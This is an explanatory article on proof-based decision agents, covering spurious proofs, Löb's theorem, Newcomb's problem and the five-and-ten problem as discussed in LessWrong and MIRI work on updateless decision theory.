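# Agents that decide by formal proof, and how a contradiction can mislead them

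## Agents, proofs and contradictions: what a reader needs first

A proof-based agent is an idealized decision-maker that chooses by searching for formal proofs. For each action open to it, the agent looks for a theorem of the form "if I take this action, the result is this utility". Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own preferences. The agent then takes the action with the highest utility it could prove. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of what makes a choice good, and uses tools from mathematical logic. Contributors to the discussion site LessWrong worked out the first versions around 2009 and 2010, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe artificial intelligence, later took them up. Nobody proposes to run such an agent as it stands. In *Toward Idealized Decision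 Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) offer theirs to define "choose the best policy" and state that it is not a practical algorithm.

These agents can be misled because in classical logic an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. An agent that can prove it will not take some action can therefore validly prove both that the action would make it rich and that the action would ruin it. Much of the work on proof-based agents since 2010 concerns when this happens, which choice it leads the agent to make, and whether a better definition of "if" would prevent it.

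### A world program with its agent inside

The usual set-up, which Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, gave in nearly this form, has two computer programs. The world program U() runs and returns a utility. Somewhere in its run it calls the agent program A(), which returns an action. Neither program takes any input, neither involves chance, and A() can read the source code of both. A very small world might look like this:

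- if A() = Left, return 1
- if A() = Right, return 3

Anyone who reads those two lines sees that Right is better, because they treat the world as a function that takes the action as input and returns 1 for Left and 3 for Right. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare this to playing a video game. The player sits outside the game, can press any button, and picks the one with the best result. But U() takes no argument, and the A() inside it is one particular program with one particular output. So U() is a constant, like the thousandth prime number, which takes work to find but has only one value.

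A() can obtain its own source code through a technique called quining. A program can't contain its full text as a quotation, because it would have to be longer than itself, so it contains a recipe for building that text instead. An English version is the instruction: Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the instruction itself. A program can build its own code in the same way and then use it in any computation, including reasoning about it. Two programs such as A() and U() can also refer to each other this way.

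Suppose that A() returns Right. Then "A() = Left" is false in the way "7 + 5 = 13" is false, because running the program to the end refutes it. An ordinary counterfactual, such as "if the wet match had been dry, it would have lit", supposes something false but possible, whereas "What if A() had returned Left?", with the code unchanged, supposes something logically impossible. Philosophers call a conditional of this kind a counterpossible. Demski and Garrabrant call it "counterlogical" and note that the need for such conditionals rules out most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning. Probability theory does not help much either. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action, which is 0/0 when the agent knows it will not take that action.

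One could replace A() with a different program that returns Left. The resulting world is possible, but it contains a different agent, and it is not obvious that what happens there is relevant to what the original agent should do.

### Reasoning about programs in arithmetic

The agent needs a formal system for its proofs, usually Peano Arithmetic (PA), which consists of the standard axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, together with mathematical induction. These axioms are about whole numbers, but PA can also be used to reason about software because it can represent every computable function. Oberhoff (2024) argues in *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* that PA seems an odd choice for this only because of an accident of history, and that this part of logic is primarily about computation and only secondarily about arithmetic.

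Statements about programs can be coded as statements about numbers. A run of a program is a finite list of states, and a single number can encode the whole list. "A() = a" is then shorthand for the statement that some number encodes a complete run of A() that ends in the action a. If A() halts and returns a, PA proves this, because writing out the run step by step gives a proof. PA then also proves A() ≠ b for every other action b.

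A formal proof is a finite string of symbols too, and checking one is mechanical. So an arithmetical formula can express "the number p encodes a correct PA proof of φ", where φ is any statement, and □φ abbreviates "there is such a p". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes □φ from the claim that PA proves φ, since the two are easy to confuse. People make that claim about PA from outside, whereas □φ is a sentence of arithmetic that can itself appear as a line in a PA proof.

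PA is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers. A sound system is also consistent, because no contradiction is true, but a consistent system can prove false statements as long as it doesn't also prove their negations. Very few mathematicians doubt that PA is sound. But it is incomplete, meaning that some true statements about the natural numbers have no proof in it. In 1931 Kurt Gödel gave an example, a sentence equivalent to the statement that PA cannot prove it. PA does not prove this sentence, so the sentence is true.

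### What follows from a false "if"

PA reads "if P then Q" as the material conditional, which means "P is false or Q is true" and nothing more. Mathematics needs it that way. "Every multiple of 4 is even" has to hold for the number 7, and it does, because 7 is not a multiple of 4. For an agent the same reading has an awkward result. Suppose A() does not return a. Then only two cases remain:

| A() = a | U() = u | if A() = a then U() = u |
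|---|---|---|
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The conditional is true on both lines, so the value of u doesn't matter. If the agent in the small world above returns Right, then "if A() = Left then U() = 1" is true, as one would hope, but so is the same statement with 0 or a million in place of 1. Only the action the agent actually takes has a single value of u that makes the conditional true.

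A commenter under Slepnev's post gave a severe example of this problem, in which the world returns 1000 if A() = 1 and 5 otherwise. The agent uses a function that assigns probabilities to logical statements instead of searching for proofs. The function assigns 99% to each of the statements "if A() = 1 then U() = 1" and "if A() = 2 then U() = 5". The agent compares 1 with 5, returns 2 and gets 5 instead of 1000. Both statements are then true, the first because its antecedent is false and the second because it describes what happened. The commenter had once hoped to vet such functions by how much probability they gave to false statements, but this function would pass that test.

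Requiring proof is an improvement. In the same world, PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 1000" from the text of U() alone. If PA also proved "if A() = 1 then U() = 1", it would follow that A() = 1 implies 1000 = 1, so PA would prove A() ≠ 1. Therefore, although the misleading conditional is true, PA can prove it only if PA can also prove A() ≠ 1.

That is also exactly where the protection ends. Once PA proves A() ≠ a, it takes four lines to get any utility whatever out of the action a:

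1. A() ≠ a. (PA has proved this.)
2. A() = a. (An assumption, for the sake of argument.)
3. A() = a, or U() = u. (From line 2: if a statement holds, so does that statement "or" any other.)
4. U() = u. (From lines 1 and 3: line 1 excludes the first alternative, so the second must hold.)

This derivation of U() = u from the assumption A() = a proves "if A() = a then U() = u". It works whatever number u is and whatever the world program does with the action. It relies on a rule logicians call explosion, by which a contradiction, here between lines 1 and 2, implies every statement.

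Soares and Fallenstein give a simple example. Three choices, High, Med and Low, lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and the "agent" is a program that only returns Low. PA easily proves that the program does not return Med, so it also proves "if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3". A procedure that looks for the choice with the best provable outcome may then report that Med is the program's best option, even though High is worth more. A spurious proof is a valid proof of this kind, which relies on the action not being taken rather than on what the action would bring about.

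A program that always returns Low hardly counts as an agent. But an agent that is still weighing its options is not always safe either, even though its output depends on a search that has not finished. The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

The proof needs only three facts about □, which Löb stated in the same paper and which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets out:

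- If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
- PA proves: if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ.
- PA proves: if □φ, then □□φ.

The arrow is the material conditional. The first fact holds because a proof is a finite object that PA can verify by calculation. The second holds because a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ can be joined and extended by one line to give a proof of ψ, using modus ponens (the rule that infers ψ from φ → ψ and φ), and PA can prove that this works. The third is the first fact stated as a theorem of PA. None of them is the claim "if φ then □φ", which fails for any statement that is true but unprovable.

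Löb's theorem is then: if PA proves □φ → φ, PA proves φ.

To prove it, we assume that PA proves □φ → φ. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence ψ for which PA proves that ψ is equivalent to (□ψ → φ). In words, ψ means "if this sentence is provable, then φ". The lemma lets arithmetical sentences refer to themselves, much as quining lets programs refer to their own source code. PA can now prove each of the following lines.

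1. ψ → (□ψ → φ). This is one half of the equivalence.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)). PA has proved line 1, so by the first fact it proves that line 1 is provable.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). From line 2, by the second fact.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). From line 3, by the second fact again.
5. □ψ → □□ψ. This is the third fact.
6. □ψ → □φ. From lines 4 and 5.
7. □ψ → φ. From line 6 and the assumption that □φ → φ.
8. ψ. Line 7 is the other side of the equivalence, so ψ itself follows.
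9. □ψ. PA has proved line 8, so the first fact applies.
10. φ. From lines 7 and 9.

The assumption □φ → φ enters only at line 7, and it looks weak. It states that if PA proves φ, then φ is true. Anyone who thinks PA is sound accepts this for every φ, including the false ones, but PA itself proves it only when it also proves φ. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, an illustrated version of the proof, concludes that a mathematical system cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent.

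Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let φ be a contradiction, written ⊥ (Arbital's *Löb's theorem* uses 0 = 1). Then □⊥ → ⊥ means that PA does not prove ⊥, which is to say that PA is consistent. If PA proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

Two consequences matter for agents, assuming PA is consistent. First, adding the false axiom □⊥ to PA gives a system that is consistent but not sound. It is consistent because a contradiction in the extended system would amount to a proof in PA that PA is consistent, which is impossible. Second, PA never proves that a statement has no proof in PA. A contradiction would prove everything, so "φ has no proof" implies "PA is consistent", which PA cannot prove. An agent that reasons in PA and searches for proofs of any length therefore can never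 prove in PA that its search for a given proof will fail.

The theorem also bears on choice more directly. Patrick LaVictoire wrote an introduction to it for MIRI, and in the passage that MIRI's *New report* (2015) reprints he explains that it shows the basic kind of self-reference involved when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. Suppose that the agent's code makes it act in a certain way if it finds a proof of φ, and that acting in this way makes φ true. PA can represent the code, so PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem PA proves φ, the agent finds the proof, and the agent acts accordingly. Nothing else has to speak in favour of φ. Whether this is welcome depends entirely on φ, which may be a statement that two programs cooperate or a statement that a perfectly good action leads to disaster. (Programs that must stop searching at some point need a version of the theorem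 for proofs of limited length, and one exists.)

### Updateless decision theory, and the case for proofs

The motive for having an agent judge its actions by theorems, despite that hazard, came from updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai (2009) proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai imagines a decision algorithm with access to its own source code S and asks what follows if S returns one output rather than another on a given input. First, every program that calls S with that input receives that output. The choice of output also settles what some programs that never call S do, because they contain another routine that always gives the same answer as S. Dai calls effects of this second kind logical consequences, and treats the physical universe as one more program with S somewhere inside it.

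Causal decision theory, the standard academic account, leaves out logical consequences. It evaluates an action by changing the agent's physical act and holding fixed whatever that act does not cause. If a second machine runs the same code, the theory also holds the second machine's behaviour fixed, and so compares situations in which one program gives two different outputs.

UDT also has the agent choose a whole policy, which assigns an action to each possible observation. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes an agent that rates every mapping from inputs to outputs by its expected utility before looking at any input, then applies the best one to whatever input arrives. The theory is called "updateless" because the agent settles its policy before it updates on what it observes. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difference this makes with a blackmailer who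 can predict the agent. The blackmailer can release a computer virus that will cost the agent at least $150 million unless it pays $100 million, but will release it only when quite sure that the agent will pay. An agent that waits until the virus is out and then picks the cheaper course pays the $100 million. An agent that compares policies chooses to refuse, so the blackmailer doesn't release the virus and the agent loses nothing. In many of the toy problems about spurious proofs, the agent observes nothing, so a policy is just an action.

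Dai's 2009 proposal leaves the task of working out logical consequences to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and lists how to do it as an open problem. One way to fill the gap is a diagram of the world in which one node stands for every occurrence of the agent's algorithm, but then somebody has to find them all. Soares and Fallenstein ask how one would recognise the same algorithm in another programming language, in deliberately obscure code, or in an opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise.

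Formal proof makes most of this work unnecessary. Suppose the world program U() contains a predictor B() that computes the agent's action in its own way. If PA proves that A() and B() return the same value, then A() = a implies B() = a, along with everything the predictor does as a result. Nobody has to label B() as a predictor, or even mention A() in the text of U(). A commenter asked Slepnev what proof search adds over the simpler recipe of replacing each visible call to A() with a constant and running the program. Slepnev answered that it adds little if the agent appears in the world only at such calls, but that it helps when the world calls a second program that provably returns the same value as A().

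There is good reason to use logic to trace the consequences of an action, but doing so means accepting logic's meaning of "if". The proof that connects the agent to an unlabelled copy of itself and the four-line proof that an untaken action is worth a million yield theorems of the same form, so a search procedure treats them alike. Soares and Fallenstein, who set out the proof-based version of UDT in detail, doubt that logical implication is the right way to make counterfactual reasoning precise, but they offer no replacement. That leaves open what an agent should make of the conditionals about an action once it has a proof that it will not take that action.

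## Newcomb's problem: an agent that takes the highest utility it can prove

In 2010 Slepnev proposed an agent that should never find such a proof in the first place. The agent program A() in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* works as follows:

1. Go through all formal proofs up to a fixed maximum length.
2. Record every theorem of the form "if A() = a then U() = u", for any action a and any utility u.
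3. Return the action from the recorded theorem with the largest u.

A() always halts, because there are only finitely many proofs to check. It never runs U(), which would call A() again and recurse forever. Slepnev suggested that A() return a random action or zero if the search finds no theorem of the right form.

Slepnev claimed credit only for this formalization and named three people whose ideas he had built on. Nesov (2010) describes what each contributed in *Controlling Constant Programs*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, had suggested in discussions of his timeless decision theory that a decision can control the world at more points than the agent's actual location. Dai had the agent infer those points itself, using a "mathematical intuition" that he left unspecified. Nesov contributed "ambient control", in which the agent assumes no location at the start and works out what its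 decision affects from its knowledge of the world program. The LessWrong entry *ambient decision theory* defines the resulting theory as a variant of UDT with first-order logic in place of Dai's intuition module.

### Two boxes and a predictor

Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. The first of two boxes contains 1,000. The second contains 1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the second box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Causal decision theory recommends taking both, since the contents are already fixed and the first box adds 1,000 whatever the second contains. But agents who follow this reasoning tend to get only 1,000, because the predictor expected them to take both boxes and left the second empty.

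If 1 stands for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, the world program U() is:

- box1 = 1000
- box2 = 0 if A() = 2, otherwise 1000000
- return box1 + box2 if A() = 2, otherwise return box2

The program calls A() twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. If A() = 1, the second line puts 1,000,000 in the second box and the third line returns it. If A() = 2, the second box is empty and the third line returns 1,000. So PA proves both "if A() = 1 then U() = 1000000" and "if A() = 2 then U() = 1000". Neither proof uses A()'s code. They only require A() to have the same value at both calls, which is true of any deterministic program without input. If these are the only theorems of the right form that the search finds, A() returns 1 and gets 1,000,000.

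Nesov calls the two theorems together a "moral argument" for one-boxing, because an agent that has proved them is justified in acting on them. The theorem about two-boxing is vacuously true, since A() returns 1. But the agent makes the first half of the theorem about one-boxing true by returning 1, and the second half follows.

If the predictor is a separate program B() with the same output, the proofs also need the fact that A() = B(), and establishing it may well require reading both programs. Nesov warns against the shortcut of rewriting the world as a function of the agent's action while leaving B() inside it unchanged. Varying only the function's input holds the prediction fixed, so two-boxing always comes out 1,000 ahead. Nesov advises putting the agent back into the world, ignoring where it was separated, and using proofs to find everything that depends on the action.

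The algorithm isn't good in every possible world. A world program could read the agent's code and penalize that particular code, and no agent can guard against this in general. Slepnev counts Newcomb's problem as "fair" because the predictor responds only to the action, not to the reasoning behind it.

### Why explosion does no harm here

The agent one-boxes only if it finds no theorem that promises more than 1,000,000 for two-boxing. If PA proved A() ≠ 2, explosion would supply such theorems at once. Slepnev argued that this cannot happen, for a reason he called "very weird", and a commenter wrote the argument out in steps. For Newcomb's problem it goes like this:

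1. Suppose PA proves two different utilities for two-boxing, say 1000 and 2000.
2. Then A() = 2 implies 1000 = 2000, so PA proves A() ≠ 2.
3. By explosion, PA proves "if A() = 2 then U() = u" for every u, including enormous ones.
4. The search finds one of these theorems. One-boxing has nothing to match it, because a second provable utility for one-boxing would give A() ≠ 1 as well, and A() has to return 1 or 2.
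5. So A() returns 2.
6. But PA proved A() ≠ 2 at step 2, so PA has proved something false.

If PA is sound, the supposition at step 1 must be wrong, and 1000 is the only utility the agent can prove for two-boxing. PA only needs to be consistent for this to hold, because it can prove A() = 2 by tracing the run of A(), and that contradicts step 2.

Steps 3 to 6 don't depend on how PA proves A() ≠ 2. Any sufficiently short proof that the agent will not two-box would lead it to two-box, so there is no such proof. Taking the maximum matters because explosion always makes the untaken action look better than the taken one, and the agent would respond by taking the untaken one.

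In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein give a version for an agent with a finite list of possible outcomes. The best outcome the agent can derive by explosion is the best one on the list, and a second action might provably lead to that outcome too. The agent can then return the second action without contradiction, and it loses nothing because it does get the best outcome.

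This protection covers only what the agent proves about itself. Step 5 holds because A() returns the action with the highest provable utility, and other programs need not follow that rule. A proof that another program won't take some action can be correct, and the theorems about that action that then follow by explosion are useless for making a decision. Slepnev wrote that an agent that reasons about another agent in this way "will fail miserably".

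Within that limit, he thought he had found a workable meaning for "could". The agent has its full source code and unlimited computing time, and exactly one action is logically possible for it. Yet it can compare its options, because it never learns from its search which ones are impossible.

### Why the agent cannot follow the argument itself

The conclusion of the argument above is that A() returns 1. One commenter asked why the agent, which also reasons about A(), can't reach the same conclusion, infer A() ≠ 2 and then prove arbitrary claims about two-boxing.

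Once the agent has its two theorems, it can predict its choice only if it knows that the rest of the search will not produce a higher number for two-boxing. Knowing this requires assuming that PA is consistent. Another commenter gave the example of an agent that has proved it gets 5 if it cooperates and 2 if it defects. This agent will cooperate, but PA cannot rule out that the search will also find a proof of "If I defect, I get 42", because an inconsistent system would prove that too. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove A() ≠ 2 this way.

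Because the search is finite, PA proves what A() returns by tracing the whole run. So A() ≠ 2 is a theorem after all, and so is every absurd claim about the rewards of two-boxing. But the trace has to include each candidate proof that A() checks, which makes it far longer than any proof the search covers, so it can't affect the agent's choice. If PA is consistent, no proof of A() ≠ 2 is short enough to leave room for explosion within the length limit, because such a proof would set off steps 3 to 6.

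One might try to give the agent the missing knowledge as an axiom. A commenter proposed one that looks like a harmless statement of utility maximization: if A() = a implies U() = u, and A() = b implies U() = v, and u is greater than v, then A() ≠ b. A reply showed that it leads to a contradiction. In Newcomb's problem the derivation is short:

1. One-boxing implies 1,000,000 and two-boxing implies 1,000, so the axiom gives A() ≠ 2.
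2. By explosion, two-boxing implies 1,000,000,000.
3. The axiom now compares 1,000,000,000 for two-boxing with 1,000,000 for one-boxing, and gives A() ≠ 1.
4. A() returns either 1 or 2, so the axioms contradict each other.

The axiom mistakenly applies to every true conditional, while the algorithm compares only those with proofs within the limit. According to the reply, the rule for turning arguments into actions should therefore not be part of the theory in which the agent looks for arguments.

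### What the length limit has to allow

First, the limit must be high enough to allow the proofs of what each action really brings about. If the world program does a long calculation before it puts 1,000,000 in the second box, the proof for one-boxing may be too long, and the agent may find only the theorem about 1,000 and take both boxes. Worse, the agent might find a spurious proof that one-boxing yields 0, while the genuine proof of 1,000,000 lies outside the limit. The two theorems together imply A() ≠ 1, but that proof is also too long for the agent to find, so nothing corrects the false impression.

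The explosion step needs some room as well. If the shortest proof of A() ≠ 2 ends just before the limit, the few extra lines that would promise an enormous utility for two-boxing don't fit. The agent has then proved that it will not take an action and has no incentive to take it anyway, so the contradiction at step 6 never arises. The limit therefore has to exceed the length of the relevant proofs by some margin. (Agents with a provability oracle have no length limit at all, and Newcomb's problem for them needs a different safeguard, the chicken rule.)

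In some worlds, no limit is long enough for the agent to prove an action's exact utility. Slepnev gave an example under his username, cousin_it (2010), in *Another attempt to explain UDT*. Action A pays $5 and action B pays $10, and the agent gets another $1 if anyone ever proves PA inconsistent. B is better, but the agent can't prove in PA whether it will get the extra dollar, so it finds no theorem that gives either action an exact utility. Nesov replied that the agent should also accept weaker theorems, which show that A yields $5 or $6 and B yields $10 or $11, and so choose B. Another commenter then changed the bonuses. A now pays $5, plus $6 if someone proves P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe. B pays $10, plus $5 if someone proves P = NP. A is probably the better choice, but an agent can't tell this if it knows only the possible totals, which are $5 or $11 for A and $10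 or $15 for B.

A longer search can also make the agent do worse. Suppose the predictor B() has much less computing power than the agent, so the agent's search includes a full trace of B(). If the trace shows that B() predicts two-boxing, the agent proves that one-boxing yields 0 and two-boxing yields 1,000. If B() predicts one-boxing, the figures are 1,000,000 and 1,001,000. Either way, the agent takes both boxes. A predictor that can work this out leaves the second box empty, and the agent gets 1,000. Slepnev called the problem "agent simulates predictor" and remarked that the existing versions of UDT "have no concept of 'stop thinking'".

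Nesov thought this problem was badly posed, because a predictor whose output doesn't depend on the agent's decision is no different from a rock with "two-boxing" written on it. Dai answered thirteen years later that the predictor does reason about the agent, and expects the agent to simulate the predictor and then take both boxes whatever the prediction is. His reply seems right about the set-up, since the predictor leaves the box empty because it knows the agent computes the prediction first. Dai still regards the problem as open.

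### Stopping early, and an inconsistent system

The agent must also finish its search before it acts. Step 4 assumes that the agent would consider an enormous utility for two-boxing however late it found it, but an agent that acts on the first acceptable proof may stop too early. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes such a failure. Its agent checks a single proof that another program supplies, and if the proof validly shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. By Löb's theorem, the other program can supply a valid proof that leads the agent to take 5 when 10 is available.

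This can happen even if nobody designs the proof searcher maliciously. Slepnev points out that a long calculation on the branch that pays 10 lengthens the natural proof but barely lengthens the spurious one, which can ignore that branch. A searcher that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs could therefore find the spurious proof first. The full search in the 2010 algorithm is slower, but it does not favour an action merely because its proof is short.

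All of this assumes that the proof system is consistent. If it isn't, and the search finds a contradiction short enough to leave room for further steps within the proof length limit, the agent can prove any utility for any action, up to the largest number that fits in a proof. Every action is then provably optimal, and the choice depends on the search order and how the program breaks ties rather than on the boxes. If the shortest contradiction is longer than the limit, the agent may never encounter the problem.

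### True statements are not enough

Dai's original algorithm in *Towards a New Decision Theory* uses probabilities instead of searching for proofs. For each possible output, its mathematical intuition assigns probabilities to the ways the relevant programs might run, and the algorithm returns the output with the highest expected utility. It would be useful to know whether Slepnev's argument also applies to this kind of agent.

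The earlier example with payoffs of 1000 and 5, from Benja Fallenstein's comment under Slepnev's post, shows that it does not. For each action a, the agent multiplies the probability of each statement "if A() = a then U() = u" by u and adds up the results. The module assigns 99% to the claim that action 1 yields 1, so the agent prefers action 2 as long as the remaining 1% doesn't go to 1000, which would raise the expected utility of action 1 to about 11.

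With proofs, taking the maximum would have prevented this, because a proof that action 1 yields 1 would lead to a proof that it yields a million, and the agent would switch to action 1. But a probability module doesn't have to accept everything that follows from what it accepts. "If A() = 1 then U() = 1000000" is just as true as the claim to which the module gave 99%, yet the module can still give it almost no probability. Fallenstein's calculation makes this more likely, because it treats different utilities for one action as mutually exclusive. That is sensible for real outcomes, but not for material conditionals with a false first half, which can all be true together. So the agent never finds an enormous utility that would make it switch to action 1.

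Slepnev responded that such a module can be "100% truthful and evil at the same time", because making true statements is not the same as making provable ones. He suggested that this distinction might be the heart of decision theory. Another reply expressed doubt that Dai's intuition module could be made to work at all, because proving that it works would require too many assumptions that real mathematical intuition does not satisfy.

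Fallenstein also noted a limit to Slepnev's argument about proofs. If the agent proves that action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 1000, the argument shows that it will take action 2 and get 1000, but not that it would have got 5 by taking action 1. It is not clear what that second claim would mean, beyond that the search found the theorem. At the time Fallenstein didn't think this was a problem in practice, and doubted that anyone could construct a world in which the algorithm intuitively failed to optimize, except by making the proofs too long. According to Slepnev's 2012 post, Fallenstein was later the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT.

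## Five dollars or ten: an agent that proves itself into the worse choice

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, so it should obviously take the ten. Slepnev's 2010 agent does, because it goes through every proof up to its length limit and picks the action with the largest utility it has proved. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches slightly differently and takes the five, even though it reasons in a sound system and makes no logical mistake.

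### The proof that misleads the agent

The world program U() pays out whatever the agent takes:

- if A() = 10, return 10
- if A() = 5, return 5

The agent program A() works as follows:

1. Spend a fixed amount of time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, return 5.
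3. Otherwise, return 10.

If the search runs for long enough, the agent always returns 5. This is surprising because taking 5 isn't better than taking 10, so one would expect the search to fail and the agent to fall back on 10.

To see why, let P be the statement "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". PA can prove each of these lines:

1. □P → A() = 5. (If P has a proof, the search finds it. P has x = 5 and y = 0, so the agent returns 5.)
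2. A() = 5 → U() = 5. (From the text of the world program. This is the first half of P.)
3. A() = 5 → A() ≠ 10. (A program returns only one value.)
4. A() ≠ 10 → (A() = 10 → U() = 0). (By explosion.)
5. A() = 5 → P. (From lines 2, 3 and 4.)
6. □P → P. (From lines 1 and 5.)
7. P. (From line 6, by Löb's theorem.)

So P has a proof, the agent finds it, and the agent takes the five dollars.

The 0 comes from line 4, where the proof uses explosion. The number 0 doesn't occur in the world program, and no action leads to it. Yet PA has not proved anything false. The agent returns 5, so the first half of P correctly describes what happens, and the second half is true because A() = 10 is false. PA also proves "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" directly from the world program. Together with P, this implies A() ≠ 10, which is also true. The agent may even find the correct theorem about taking 10 during its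 search, but it doesn't use it, because a statement with x = 5 and y = 10 doesn't trigger the second rule.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, since taking ten dollars looks bad only because the agent takes five. They also point out that further thought doesn't remove the error. Searching longer causes it, whereas an agent that gives up early finds no proof of P and takes the ten dollars by default.

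In this world, P is equivalent to the prediction A() = 5, although it looks like a comparison of two options. Line 5 gives one direction of the equivalence. For the other, P and the correct theorem about taking 10 together rule out A() = 10, leaving only 5. The remaining statements with x greater than y give 10 as the payoff for taking 5. Each of them rules out both actions, so PA can't prove them if it is consistent. In effect, the agent's program is "if I can prove that I will take 5, take 5; otherwise take 10". *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, a post on LessWrong, makes this reduction and compares it to a choice between coffee, worth 1, and a fatal act, worth −100. If an agent's rule is to commit the fatal act when it proves that it will, Löb's theorem supplies the proof. Leaving out the utilities makes it easier to see that proving one will do something is no reason to do it.

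### Having a proof and finding it

Line 1 of the derivation assumes that the agent will find the proof of P and act on it. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how much depends on this assumption. His agent faces the same two bills but treats them alike. It looks for a theorem of the form "if A() = a then U() = u" for each action, and once it has one theorem for each, it takes the action with the higher utility. The argument that this agent takes 5 goes:

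1. PA proves "if A() = 5 then U() = 5".
2. The agent finds that proof. (∗)
3. Suppose that A() = 5 is provable. Then A() ≠ 10 is provable, and so, by explosion, is "if A() = 10 then U() = 0".
4. The agent finds that proof. (∗)
5. The agent compares 5 with 0 and returns 5.
6. So if A() = 5 is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, A() = 5 is provable, and the agent takes 5.

Benson-Tilsen's asterisks mark the places where the argument moves from "there is a proof" to "the agent will find it". At step 4 that move is doubtful, because "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" also has a proof. If the agent finds that proof first, it compares 5 with 10 and takes the ten dollars. Step 4 holds only if PA can prove that a proof of utility 0 for taking 10, if one exists, comes earlier in the search than a proof of any other utility for taking 10.

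If the existence of a proof were enough, the same argument would also show that the agent returns 10. Suppose that A() = 10 is provable. Then "if A() = 5 then U() = 0" is provable by explosion, and so is "if A() = 10 then U() = 10". The agent finds both, compares 0 with 10 and returns 10. By Löb's theorem, A() = 10 is provable. PA would then prove both that the agent returns 5 and that it returns 10, a contradiction. So at least one of the two arguments must fail for any particular agent, and its search order determines which. Benson-Tilsen concludes that this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous, and his paper calculates the choice for a simple class of search orders that the agent knows.

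Demski and Garrabrant's agent doesn't need to know its search order, because a proof that taking 10 is better doesn't end the search and so can't pre-empt a proof of P. All the statements that do end the search lead to the same action, taking 5. The argument for 10 also fails for this agent, but for a different reason. A proof in PA that the agent returns 10 would have to show that the search finds no proof with x greater than y. Tracing the whole search would show this, but the resulting proof would be too long for the agent to find.

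Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making 5 the response to a proof and 10 the default. They then consider an agent that accepts any proof about the payoffs of both actions and takes the better one. If it checks short proofs first, it takes the ten dollars, because the true payoffs are very easy to prove here. But in a world with the same payoffs that is much harder to predict, the shortest proof may well be spurious, because the difficulty lengthens only the proof of the true payoffs, as Slepnev had noted.

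A spurious proof can also help the agent. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev imagines a world in which the branch that takes a long time to compute pays 0 instead of 10. An agent that prefers short proofs might then choose the right action because of a spurious proof. So a good choice doesn't guarantee that the agent compared the real consequences of its actions.

### Which search rules are at risk

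Sources appear to disagree about whether Slepnev's agent has this problem. Slepnev argued in 2010 that his agent can't be misled in this way. But Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, calls Slepnev's system vulnerable and contrasts it with one that isn't, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had described earlier that year.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent takes an action a only if it has proved "if I take a, then G", where G says that some goal is achieved. It doesn't need to know what would happen if it acted otherwise. When it takes a because of such a proof, the "if" part is true, so G is also true as long as the proof system is sound. Explosion can't mislead this agent if the system is sound. Suppose the agent proved "if I take a, then G" only because it had already proved that it would not take a. It would then take a, making the earlier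 theorem false, but a sound system proves no false theorems.

Fallenstein describes Slepnev's system as proving a utility for every action and then taking the action with the highest utility. When such an agent takes 5, PA proves A() ≠ 10. So it is "not obviously inconsistent", in Fallenstein's words, for the agent to have taken 5 because it proved that taking 5 yields 5 and taking 10 yields 1.

Whether this is possible depends on when the agent stops searching. An agent that stops as soon as it has one theorem for each action, like Benson-Tilsen's, can act on the claim that 10 yields 1, as Fallenstein describes. The algorithm in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* keeps searching up to its limit, so after proving that taking 10 yields 1, it would go on to prove that taking 10 yields an enormous utility, as with two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. If the limit leaves room for this,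 the 2010 agent can't take 5 for the reason Fallenstein gives. Fallenstein's evidence for the vulnerability is Slepnev's 2012 example, in which the agent accepts a single proof from another program and, like Benson-Tilsen's, doesn't search through all proofs.

So both claims are right about different searches:

| Search rule | What the agent does with 5 and 10 |
|---|---|
| Check all proofs up to the limit and take the action with the largest utility | Takes 10, if the limit leaves enough room |
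| Stop at one theorem for each action and take the better one | Depends on the order of the search |
| Take 10 unless there is a proof that 5 is better | Takes 5, if the search is long enough |
| Take an action that provably yields at least 7 | Takes 10 |

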